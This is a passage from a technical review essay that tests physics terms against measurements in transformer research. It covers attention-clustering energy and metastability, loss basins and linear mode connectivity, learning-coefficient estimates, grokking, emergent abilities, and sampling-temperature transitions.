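The first controller raises the temperature when it detects a loop, by an amount calculated from the logit gaps. At a base temperature of 0.3, it reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The second deletes the loop back to its first token, forbids that token at that position and continues from there. At a temperature of 0.5, this removed every exact loop but left 91% of the texts repetitive. The third adjusts the temperature after every token, according to how repetitive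 and how surprising the recent text is. Its share of coherent texts ranged from 21% to 83%. Farid had tuned it on three of the 40 prompts, and with those excluded its best result was 82%, the same as with the fixed temperature.

Farid's explanation is that the context holds the trap, while the controllers change only the noise. This fits the first controller better than the second, which removes the repeated phrase from the context. The low base temperature may be part of the problem, since even at a fixed temperature of 0.6, fewer than 25% of texts were coherent. The escape law describes when a text leaves an exact loop, but the text can still repeat itself afterward in slightly different words.

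## Energy and metastability in theories of attention

Mathematicians brought energy and metastability into the study of attention by proving that a simplified transformer has an energy function and long-lived clusters of tokens. Others later checked whether trained transformers behave the same way. In most other work so far, researchers first measured something in a trained model and then borrowed a physics term for it.

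### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles that attract one another. Each token is a vector of length 1, and so a point on a sphere. The fixed length stands in for the normalisation in a real transformer. Depth becomes a continuous time t, and token i moves according to

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

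The dot product xᵢ·xⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The aᵢⱼ are attention weights, and each token moves towards the weighted average of all the tokens. Pᵢ removes the part of that average that points along xᵢ, which keeps the token on the sphere. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply attention focuses. At β = 0 all tokens get equal weight, and at large β only the closest ones get much weight.

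The learned matrices for queries, keys and values (Q, K and V) are all identity matrices here, as in the exact match between attention and a Hopfield update, so they leave the vectors unchanged. Unlike the stored patterns of a Hopfield network, which stay fixed, the tokens here all move at once.

### An energy that can only rise

The energy of an arrangement of n tokens is

E = (1/2βn²) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ),

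which is larger when the tokens are closer together. Physicists usually define energy so that it falls, and a minus sign would convert one convention into the other. Geshkovski and colleagues' proof that E rises comes down to one equation:

dE/dt = (1/n²) Σᵢ Zᵢ ‖dxᵢ/dt‖²,

where Zᵢ is the denominator of token i's attention weights. Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so E rises whenever any token moves. As with Hopfield's energy, this rules out cycles.

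E is highest when all the tokens coincide. In three or more dimensions and at any β, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. Two tokens at exactly opposite points are an exception, because neither pulls the other sideways, but the slightest displacement sets them moving. Geshkovski and colleagues take this clustering theorem from earlier work and prove that convergence is exponentially fast if the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) had already proved clustering in a version without normalisation, where the tokens can gather at the corners of a polytope or along hyperplanes.

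Taken literally, the theorem describes a useless language model, since tokens with identical vectors would all lead to the same prediction. The mathematical model is more realistic before it reaches this end state.

### Clusters that take exponentially long to merge

Suppose the tokens have formed two equally large clusters, separated by an angle θ. The equation of motion then reduces to

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ))).

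If β is 10, two clusters 10° apart approach each other at about 9° per unit of time, while two clusters 90° apart approach at about 0.005°. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, and the resulting clusters then hardly move. Two clusters that start 90° apart take about 3 units of time to come within 10° of each other if β is 1, 18 if β is 5, and 1,130 if β is 10.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved in general that the tokens stay near an arrangement of several clusters for an exponentially long time before they collapse to one. According to the review *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), the logarithm of the time until clusters merge grows in proportion to β. The tokens move very slowly near such an arrangement because the slope of the energy there is exponentially small.

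On a suitable time scale, the energy stays flat for long stretches and jumps up whenever two clusters merge. In our example with β = 5, the clusters spend 14.5 of the 18 time units moving from 90° to 60° apart, while E rises only from 7.5 to 8.0. E then climbs to 14.3 in the last 3.5 units.

The clusters of tokens are "metastable" in the sense that they approach each other continually but extremely slowly, with no barrier between them. In the usual case in physics, a barrier keeps the system in its current state. Supercooled water, for example, stays liquid until a disturbance carries it across the barrier that separates it from ice.

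### What trained transformers do differently

The proofs depend on assumptions that trained models break.

| Simplified model | Trained transformers |
|---|---|
| Q, K and V are identity matrices | Training sets them, and they can push tokens apart or rotate them |
| Every layer has the same weights | Each layer usually has its own |
| One attention head and no MLP | Many heads, and an MLP in every layer |
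| Every token attends to every other | In GPT-2, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens |
| All vectors have length 1 | The residual stream often grows from layer to layer |
| Time runs on without end | The model stops after a fixed number of layers |

Geshkovski and colleagues looked at one trained model, ALBERT XLarge, which applies the same layer repeatedly. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, the number of token pairs with a cosine similarity near 1 grew over the model's 24 layers and kept growing when they applied the layer up to 48 times. This illustrates the theory, but one paragraph in one model is a weak test of it.

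Later theories relax some of the assumptions. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With identity matrices, the first token never moves, so if all the tokens end at one point, it must be the first token's position. In simulations, several clusters formed first and barely moved until at least t = 500. The paper treats these clusters as more relevant in practice than the final state, because time in the model corresponds to depth.

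Mudarisov and colleagues added the MLP to the theory as a second force on each token. They proved that the tokens stay spread out if this force keeps two groups of them in separate regions, but they don't claim that trained models typically meet the conditions. Farid's review lists further extensions from 2026, including one by Kuehn and Yoon for symmetric weights and one by Agazzi and colleagues for transformers with MLPs. In the latter, noise can draw the tokens together.

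### Testing the predictions on GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

The most detailed test is *Part 1*, the opening post of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong about metastable clusters in trained transformers. *Part 1* examined four sizes of GPT-2 with 12 to 48 layers, BERT-base, and two sizes of ALBERT. ALBERT reuses one layer, so *Part 1* could run it for 48 or more iterations and treat depth as time. The main prompts were English texts of about 23 to 489 tokens. Later additions were code, mathematical notation and text in another language, but the results for the full set are not yet final.

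The author scaled every token's vector to length 1 and measured the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This share increased with depth in every model. In ALBERT-base it reached about 1, and the vectors were spread over only about 1.4 dimensions. In GPT-2 small it reached 0.87 to 0.97 on long prompts. In ALBERT-xlarge, the model Geshkovski and colleagues had used as their example, it stayed below about 0.30 even after 48 iterations.

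A high share doesn't necessarily mean that attention has drawn tokens together. Suppose every token's vector is the sum of the same component of length 4 and its own component of length 1, with all of these components perpendicular to one another. Every pair of vectors then has a cosine of 16/17, or about 0.94, although their individual components have a cosine of 0. The post also uses measures that are less open to this problem, such as CKA, which subtracts the average vector before comparing how the tokens are arranged in consecutive layers.

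To test for metastability, the author looked for plateaus, defined as at least three consecutive layers in which the share of close pairs varies by less than 10% of its average. All the models had them. CKA also stayed near 1 for several layers at a time and then dropped sharply, and most tokens kept the same nearest neighbour during these stretches. The agreement between measures is useful because the plateau rule would also count three layers with no close pairs, or three in which all the tokens had already merged.

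In GPT-2, plateaus may also have a simpler cause. As the residual stream grows, each addition changes its direction less, so the tokens' directions could stabilize even if attention's updates stayed just as large. ALBERT rescales its vectors in every layer, so it gives a cleaner test. On a Wikipedia paragraph, clusters in ALBERT-base lasted about 5 iterations on average and 27 at most, with about 57 mergers in 48 iterations. Cluster lifetimes varied widely, but an average of 5 iterations is far from exponentially long.

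### Timescales and dimension

Metastability also requires clusters to last much longer than they take to form. The post's measurements don't yet support its claim that this separation of timescales is confirmed above a certain depth. The author originally divided the length of the plateaus by the number of layers a model needed to collapse a different input, a single token repeated many times. This gave ratios of 8.0 for BERT and 8.2 for GPT-2 large, but 0.45 for GPT-2 medium. BERT's ratio is high mainly because BERT collapsed the repeated token at the first layer.

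The author has withdrawn these ratios and will replace them with the time until clusters merge divided by the time they took to form, both measured in the same run. Those results aren't available yet. Under the old measure, ALBERT-base scored 1.06 to 1.25 and ALBERT-xlarge 0.25, so the models closest to the theory showed some of the weakest separation.

The author also tested the prediction that tokens collapse faster in higher dimensions, and found the reverse. ALBERT-base, with 768 dimensions, collapsed within about 24 iterations, while ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048, had not collapsed after 48. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. The clustering theorem covers every dimension from three upwards, and the result on speed requires only at least as many dimensions as tokens, a condition both models meet for these prompts. The two models also have different learned weights,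 and even in the simplified model, doubling the value matrix would double every token's speed.

The post's figures don't fit its alternative explanation, that collapse speed depends on the spectral radius of the value matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue). A smaller radius should mean slower collapse, but BERT, one of the fast models, has a radius of 0.94, while the slow ALBERT-xlarge has 1.278. The author also estimates that ALBERT-xlarge needs about 75 iterations to collapse, using the formula log(0.9)/log(1.278), which equals −0.43.

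### What the falling energy takes away

The energy, E, gave the clearest result. The author calculated it after every layer for β values of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. In every model and for every prompt, E fell at some layer, although it rose overall from the first layer to the last. The author now counts a fall only if E drops by more than 0.1%, because under an earlier rule rounding errors could count as falls when β was large. The author still needs to rerun the large-β calculations under the new rule.

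This shows that trained transformers don't follow the energy law for identity matrices, but they might follow a different one. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that if QᵀK is symmetric and equal to V, an energy with Vxᵢ·xⱼ in place of xᵢ·xⱼ always rises. The post didn't test any energy that includes the learned weights.

Such an energy need not exist for general weights. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) shows that self-attention can have recurrent dynamics when certain assumptions fail. No function of the tokens' positions can keep increasing around a cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the tokens return to their starting positions.

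When E always rises, we know without running the model that its tokens can't cycle, and the shape of E explains why clusters last. If E can also fall, neither conclusion follows. E still measures how tightly the tokens cluster, but we could call it a "clustering score" without losing anything. Renaming the energy in a Hopfield network with symmetric weights wouldn't matter either, because the update rule guarantees that the energy changes in only one direction. No such guarantee is known for a trained transformer.

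"Metastable" doesn't depend on the energy in the same way. The 2026 paper on chaos states that neither clustering nor metastability requires an energy that the tokens climb. Causal attention, for example, loses this structure, as Farid notes, but its clusters still last. We can therefore define a metastable cluster by how long it takes to form, how long it lasts and whether it eventually merges.

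This would make "metastable" an operational term if researchers also set a minimum ratio of duration to formation time and compared trained models with untrained ones. *Part 1* proposes a ratio of at least 3. Its summary reports that no clusters appeared in an untrained ALBERT-base, but its closing notes list that control's results as still to come. So far, the evidence supports plateaus in trained models but doesn't establish whether they are metastable.

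### Do untrained models cluster?

Farid's measurements on GPT-2 seem to show the opposite of that control. Farid scaled the token vectors to length 1 and calculated the length of their average,

ρ = ‖(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ‖,

which is 1 if all the tokens point the same way and close to 0 if many tokens point in unrelated directions. Across 20 prompts, ρ rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers of a GPT-2 with random weights, much as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. So alignment grew with depth in the untrained GPT-2 but not in the trained one, whereas the LessWrong post reports clustering in trained models but not in its untrained one.

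The two measures can differ for the same tokens. The square of ρ is the average cosine over all pairs, counting each token with itself. If every pair of two different tokens in a long text has a cosine of 0.64, ρ is about 0.80, but none of those pairs exceeds the threshold of 0.9. Tokens in an untrained network could therefore become strongly aligned without any clustering by the post's measure.

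Conversely, clusters can form without changing ρ. Suppose all pairs of tokens start with a cosine of 0.66, so that ρ is 0.81. If the tokens then split into two tight, equally large clusters 71° apart, the average cosine and ρ stay the same, but the share of close pairs rises from zero to about half. Farid's flat curve is therefore compatible with clusters forming in the trained model.

This doesn't explain everything, because both studies measured trained GPT-2 small. If 97% of pairs have a cosine above 0.9, ρ must be at least 0.91, which is higher than Farid's averages. The 97% comes from a long prompt and is the highest value at any layer. Farid averaged over prompts and measured the stream only as it entered each layer, which leaves out the last layer's output. Either difference might explain the gap.

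The untrained models also differ. GPT-2 has a causal mask and separate random weights in each layer, while ALBERT attends in both directions and repeats one random layer. They apply normalisation at different points. Farid mentions a 2024 result by Wu and colleagues that the mask and normalisation determine whether tokens collapse, so there is no reason to expect the two architectures to behave alike. Geshkovski and colleagues' simulations with random Q, K and V matrices showed clustering, which fits Farid's result better, but the simulations had no MLPs. Calculating both measures for trained and untrained versions of both models would show how much of the disagreement is real.

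On energy, the two studies agree. When β is small,

E ≈ 1/(2β) + ρ²/2,

so E falls when alignment falls. In Farid's trained GPT-2, the average ρ dropped from 0.81 to 0.76 at some point, and this version of the energy must have dropped with it.

Farid suggests, but has not tested, that the learned matrices and MLPs oppose alignment in the trained model. Mudarisov and colleagues' finding that the MLP often spreads tokens out again after attention supports this for MLPs, because their measure of spread is 1 − ρ². Such spreading could explain both Farid's flat curve and the falls in energy. The LessWrong post instead suggests that the value matrix has negative eigenvalues, which would make attention itself push some tokens apart. The post compares only whole layers, so measuring E between the attention and the MLP of each layer would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

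## Loss basins and phase transitions

Training comes closer to having an energy function than a transformer's layers do, because each training step is meant to lower the loss. A step can still raise the loss, because its gradient comes from one random batch. But researchers can calculate the loss for any setting of the weights, so claims about basins in weight space are easier to test than claims about basins in activation space.

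A loss basin is a connected low-loss region of weight space around a trained solution. It is defined by the loss alone, but the path of the weights during training also depends on the learning rate and the optimizer, so a loss basin need not be a basin of attraction.

### Testing whether two models share a basin

The usual test mixes the weights of two trained models, A and B, and measures the loss at points on the straight line between them:

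θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α from 0 to 1.

*BUMP* (2026) gives the standard definition of the loss barrier as the highest loss on the straight line between two models' weights, minus the average loss of the two models. If both models have a loss of 0.3 and the loss between them peaks at 0.9, the barrier is 0.6. Researchers call two models linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. The definition assumes that the two models are about equally good. If their losses are 0.2 and 0.6 and the loss rises evenly in between, the barrier is 0.2 even though there is no hump. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) avoids this by measuring how far the loss rises above a straight line between the two models' losses.

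Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the test on image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They copied a network, trained both copies on the same data in different random orders, and counted them as connected if the error along the line between their weights rose by less than 2 percentage points. When they made the copies before training, all but the smallest networks failed the test, and the error rose to the level of random guessing. When they made the copies 3% of the way through training for one network, or 20% for a larger one, the copies ended up connected. So from an early point in training, the random order of the data no longer affected which linearly connected region these networks reached.

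A low loss barrier on the straight line between two models shows that they lie in the same low-loss region, but a high one doesn't show that they lie in different regions, because a curved low-loss path may connect them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) studies such paths between independently trained models, where the midpoint of the straight line often has a very high loss. But some networks do have separate regions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs narrow networks whose zero-loss solutions form disconnected pieces, and proves that different optimizers reach different pieces.

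Two models can also compute the same function with different weights. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute tanh(x) + tanh(3x). Swapping the units changes the weights from (1, 3) to (3, 1) but leaves the function unchanged. The average of the two sets of weights is (2, 2), which gives a different function, 2 tanh(2x). Averaging the weights of two equivalent networks can therefore raise the loss.

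Transformers have many such symmetries. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) searched for ones that would lower the barrier between independently trained Pythia models. For example, they rotated the residual stream and adjusted the weights that read from and write to it so that each model still computed the same function.

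| Pythia model | Barrier without alignment | After matching similar weights | After learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Most of the original barrier therefore came from how the two models arranged their weights. A barrier of 0.23 still lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth, and the barrier for OLMo-7B remained much higher than for Pythia. The alignment also moves the models in weight space before comparing them, and the original billion-parameter models still have a barrier of 4.60 on the line between them. Whether two models share a loss basin depends on how their weights are arranged, so it is a poor guide to whether they compute different things.

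Basins can be more informative when the models start from the same pretrained weights. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) compared BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in their random seeds and did about equally well on ordinary test data, but they formed two groups separated by loss barriers. On specially written sentences, one group largely ignored word order, while the other used sentence structure. A model's group predicted its behavior on these sentences much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

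On a paraphrase task, Juneja and colleagues also tracked the groups during fine-tuning. Models near the border sometimes drifted to the other group, while those near the centre moved more firmly into their own. This is some evidence for a basin of attraction. A stronger test would be to move a model's weights part of the way towards the other group, resume training and see where they end up. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make language models less stable, unlike the small vision models it tested, so longer pretraining doesn't reliably make fine-tuning runs end in the same place.

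### Weighing loss against degeneracy

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks which low-loss region is more probable in the light of the data. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and raises the probability of those that fit the data well. The result is the posterior. The probability of a region is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy. For a large number of samples n, Watanabe showed that

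F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

L is the loss of the best solution in the region, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss that low. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above L shrinks roughly like ε^λ.

Suppose a model has a single weight w. If the loss is w², reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the range of acceptable weights 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only about 3 times narrower, and λ is 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If a model has d weights and the data fully determine all of them, λ is d/2. In neural networks, many changes to the weights leave the loss the same, so λ is usually less than d/2, and researchers call such solutions degenerate.

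The formula trades accuracy against degeneracy. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 2, while solution B has a loss of 0.40 and a λ of 10.

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.2 | 86.1 | A |
| 497 | 260.9 | 260.9 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 513.8 | 469.1 | B |

With few samples, the posterior favours the cruder but more degenerate solution A. B's advantage in loss grows in proportion to n and A's advantage only with ln n, so B overtakes A at about 497 samples. The change is fairly abrupt, with the odds going from 10 to 1 for A at 469 samples to 10 to 1 for B at 524. If both values of λ were ten times larger, as they might be in a bigger model, B would overtake A at about 7,100 samples. The same shift in odds would still take only about 50 samples, which is less than 1% of the samples needed to reach the crossover, instead of 11%.

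### Estimating λ in transformers

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer, so researchers estimate it by disturbing the weights. They start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly take small gradient steps with added noise, a procedure known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. An extra term pulls the weights back towards w* like a spring. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*),

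where β is an inverse temperature that controls the noise. For a single weight in a quadratic bowl without the spring, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), however steep the bowl is. The estimate is therefore 1/2, as it should be. In a w⁴ valley it is 1/4.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied this estimator throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly stopped changing, then looked for changes in the model. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. It then learned common short phrases and began to use the positions of tokens. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed the induction circuit, first the heads that attend to the previous token and then the induction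 heads. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

The method found most of these stages without a prior description of them, and other random seeds gave similar divisions. But the estimate of λ fell in the third stage. In the standard account of Bayesian learning, as in our example, the posterior instead moves to solutions with a higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet fully explains such decreases. They also applied the estimator to weights that were still changing, although λ is defined only at a minimum.

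Later work found problems with the estimator itself. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested it on deep linear networks, for which λ can be calculated exactly. There is no general proof that the sampler converges in such models, and existing guarantees rest on assumptions that these networks violate. In the 10-million-parameter networks, the step sizes at which SGLD's estimates were right on average also made many runs diverge. SGLD can also return plausible but wrong values, without any obvious warning, when the step size is too large. A version that rescales the steps for each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adds that the standard estimator probably has a bias that depends on the step size. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) reports that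 researchers often choose a value of β at which the sampler behaves well, so this choice is also partly a matter of convenience.

At larger scale, the sampler may not stay near the model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the spring was strong enough to hold the sampler near the model, the estimate reflected only the spring.

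Ji and colleagues instead sampled weights only where the predictions hardly changed. The loss there was almost perfectly quadratic, so the estimate came almost entirely from ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory. The estimate also kept growing as they gave the loss more influence relative to the spring, so this model had no stable value to call λ. At the high end of their range, increasing that influence tenfold roughly quadrupled the estimate.

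They also checked whether this geometry shows which parts of the model matter. They had used interventions alone to identify 26 attention heads and MLPs that help Pythia-1B match brackets. For each of the model's 144 components, they compared how the curvature changed between checkpoints with how the effect of removing that component changed. The median correlation was 0.51, but it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across the model. Most of the agreement therefore came from trends that all the components shared. Other measures, such as how much the predictions respond to scaling a component's output, were more specific to individual components.

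### Samples are not training steps

In Watanabe's formula, n is the number of samples. A training run usually changes the weights while the dataset stays fixed, so the formula doesn't give the step at which a model will switch solutions. Noisy gradient descent can behave somewhat like sampling from a posterior, and Hoogland and colleagues cite experiments on small autoencoders in which both gradient descent and Bayesian inference switched rapidly between solutions. But they say the general connection between gradient descent and Bayesian inference is not yet understood.

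In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, fails on unseen ones for a long time and then abruptly succeeds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) describes this as a move from a memorising basin with a high λ to a generalising basin with a lower one. Both basins have almost no training loss, so the two-term formula favours the one with the lower λ at any dataset size. The theory can therefore explain why the network ends up at the generalising solution, but not why it takes so long to get there. Cullen and colleagues accept this and attribute the timing to the dynamics of training.

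Cullen and colleagues' evidence that generalising solutions have a lower λ is also mixed. In two-layer networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), the estimated λ, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples improved. This supports their account, but their exact formulas don't. For addition modulo p with K hidden units, the formula for memorising solutions gives at most pK/2, while the one for typical generalising solutions gives K(3p − 1)/2, about three times as much. The first formula treats the hidden weights as fixed and the second doesn't, so they aren't directly comparable. Cullen and colleagues note that a generalising solution could have a lower λ if many of its hidden units were redundant. To get below pK/2, it would have to use no more than about a third of them.

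### Susceptibilities

A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in response to a weak external field. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The field becomes a small shift in the training data, for example towards more code, and the response is the expected change in a part of the model, such as an attention head. Researchers can estimate this response without retraining the model. As in physics, they can calculate the response to a weak disturbance from how quantities fluctuate together without it, so they only need to sample weights near those of the trained model.

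In a model with 3 million parameters, these responses separated groups of heads with known functions. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) then found 510 interpretable clusters of responses in Pythia-14M, about half of which matched features from sparse autoencoders. The clusters stayed coherent when the researchers measured the responses in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

*Patterning* (2026) works backwards from a desired change in the model to the training data that should cause it. Reweighting the data in this way made the induction circuit of a small language model form earlier or later. In a synthetic task with parentheses, the same approach selected which of two algorithms the network learned.

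This makes "susceptibility" a predictive term on our scale, because the theory implied an intervention that then worked. The method assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours, and the successful interventions are some evidence for this in small models. They don't remove the doubts about sampling, which *Structural Inference* calls its main limitation, because an estimate could be wrong in size and still point in a useful direction.

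### What a phase transition requires

A phase transition needs a control parameter, which the experimenter sets, and an order parameter, a measured quantity that tells one phase from the other. The change in the order parameter also has to become sharper as the system grows. In the simplest model of a magnet, the control parameter is the temperature T and the order parameter is the magnetisation m, which satisfies

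m = tanh(m/T).

At T = 0.5 this is the fixed-point equation for our rule x → tanh(2x), and m is 0.957. As T rises, m falls to about 0.53 at T = 0.9 and is zero from T = 1 upwards. In a magnet with only 20 spins, the average strength of the magnetisation would fall smoothly around T = 1. The curve has a corner there only in the limit of infinitely many spins. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps.

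A steep curve indicates a phase transition only if it gets steeper in larger systems and the change settles at a particular value of the control parameter. Our choice between solutions A and B meets the first condition, because the change took up a smaller share of the dataset when λ was larger. Farid argues that transformers can't show such a transition over depth, because they have a small, fixed number of layers.

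| Case | Control parameter | Order parameter | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Temperature | Magnetisation | Number of spins |
| Grokking | Amount of training data | Accuracy on unseen examples | Width of the network |
| Abilities that appear with scale | Size of the model | Score on a task | Something other than model size |
| Generated text | Sampling temperature | Correlation between distant words | Length of the text and of the context |

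### Grokking

People usually plot grokking against training time, which isn't a control parameter. Supercooled water may freeze suddenly after an hour, but physicists locate the transition at a temperature.

Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2024). They studied solvable models in which a two-layer network learns from a known "teacher" function, and derived the state that noisy training settles into. In the limit of large networks, their theory gives a first-order transition between states with and without useful internal features. These models meet all three requirements. Cullen and colleagues also mention work by Žunkovič and Ilievski, who solved other grokking models exactly and derived how long grokking takes.

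The best-known evidence from trained transformers points to a gradual process. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked modular addition. The transformer used a circuit built from sines and cosines, and their measures of this circuit improved steadily well before accuracy on unseen examples jumped. A gradual change can produce such a jump because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. If the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score rises slowly from −2 to 2 on most examples, accuracy jumps when the difference passes zero.

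These results don't contradict each other, since one describes how the final state varies with the conditions of training and the other describes how a single run changes over time. But the solvable models can't establish a phase transition in a transformer. Cullen and colleagues varied the width of their networks to test their formula for λ, not to see whether grokking becomes sharper. A direct test would be to train networks of several widths on different amounts of data until they stop changing. If there is a transition, the rise in accuracy should be steeper in wider networks but occur at the same share of the data.

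### Abilities that appear with scale

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. The next year, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and is scored all-or-nothing, the score can jump suddenly even though the accuracy per token rises steadily with model size.

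| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

The second column looks like a sudden ability, although the model has improved gradually. Scores that give partial credit often removed the jump.

Not all sudden abilities disappear this way. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Models that differ only in their random seed can either learn a skill or fail to, with few in between, and larger models succeed more often. The share of successful seeds can therefore change gradually with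 model size while the curve for any one seed jumps.

Outcomes that fall into two groups, with few in between, resemble the two coexisting phases of a first-order transition. This is the closest match so far, but it doesn't meet the third requirement, that the change become sharper as some quantity grows. That quantity can't be model size, which is already the control parameter, and none of these studies shows the change sharpening with any other quantity. Calling the change a "phase transition" therefore adds little to calling it a "threshold" or "jump".

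### Text at different temperatures

Sampling temperature is a proper control parameter, because the user can set it and hold it fixed. Models tend to repeat themselves at low temperatures and become incoherent at high ones. In *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (2024), Nakaishi and colleagues reported a critical temperature between these regimes. Near it, correlations within the text decayed slowly with distance, following a power law, as they do in a magnet at its critical point. The paper's measures also grew with the length of the text, so this work addresses all three requirements.

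However, a strict transition can't occur in a model with a fixed context window. If such a model samples from its whole vocabulary, every token has some chance of being next, so the average properties of a long enough text must vary smoothly with temperature. A one-dimensional Ising magnet has no transition for much the same reason. The growth that Nakaishi and colleagues measured must eventually level off, though perhaps only in texts far longer than anyone generates. To support a transition in the limit of long context windows, researchers would have to show that the change gets sharper in models with longer windows.

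In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), Arnold and colleagues searched for transitions without choosing an order parameter in advance. They measured how much the probabilities of whole outputs change when a setting such as the temperature changes slightly, and looked for peaks. These peaks are useful for finding candidate transitions, but a peak shows only where the output changes fastest, and almost any system that changes unevenly has one.

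Farid's later experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia confirmed that coherent text appears only in a narrow range of temperatures, and that for some prompts it appears at no temperature. The reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B behaved similarly on maths problems, with the highest accuracy at a temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures it kept reworking the same step until it ran out of tokens. The lower edge of this range may not be a critical temperature, though. If the logit gap in a repetition loop levels off, the temperature needed to escape the loop keeps falling as the text gets longer. In a phase transition, that temperature would settle at a fixed value above zero.

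## Whether the vocabulary claims more than the measurements show

In several of the studies above, a plainer word than "attractor" or "basin" would have described the result just as well. This would be harmless if everyone read the physics terms loosely, but the terms may also lead people to believe things that nobody has measured. We can state the worry as an argument:

1. Using a physics term commits us to further claims. If something is an attractor, states should return to it after a disturbance and stay there, and its basin should have a boundary.
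2. Many studies that use these terms measure only that some states lie close together, or that something changed.
3. Readers accept the further claims along with the term.
4. So people believe more than the evidence supports.

The conclusion follows from the three premises unless readers have separate evidence for the further claims. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### Do the terms commit anyone to anything?

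Words often change meaning when they move between fields. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists don't contradict themselves when they split one. Authors can also explain how they are using a term. Nishikawa and colleagues state that their basins are not basins of attraction, and Ko and Geiping introduce their "attractor-like basins" as an analogy. If authors redefine a term, they are no longer committed to what it implied in its original field.

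Giving a term a new meaning works only if no conclusion depends on the old one. Ko and Geiping go on to write that models' attractors "draw" their conversation partners. Their averages don't fit this well, because models moved sideways more than they moved towards their partners' usual endpoints. GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily influenced model, ended at most about 14% closer to its partner's usual endpoint than it would have without the partner, and Claude Haiku ended slightly further away. The final messages in a debate did become more alike, but that can happen without either model having an attractor.

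### Do the studies measure so little?

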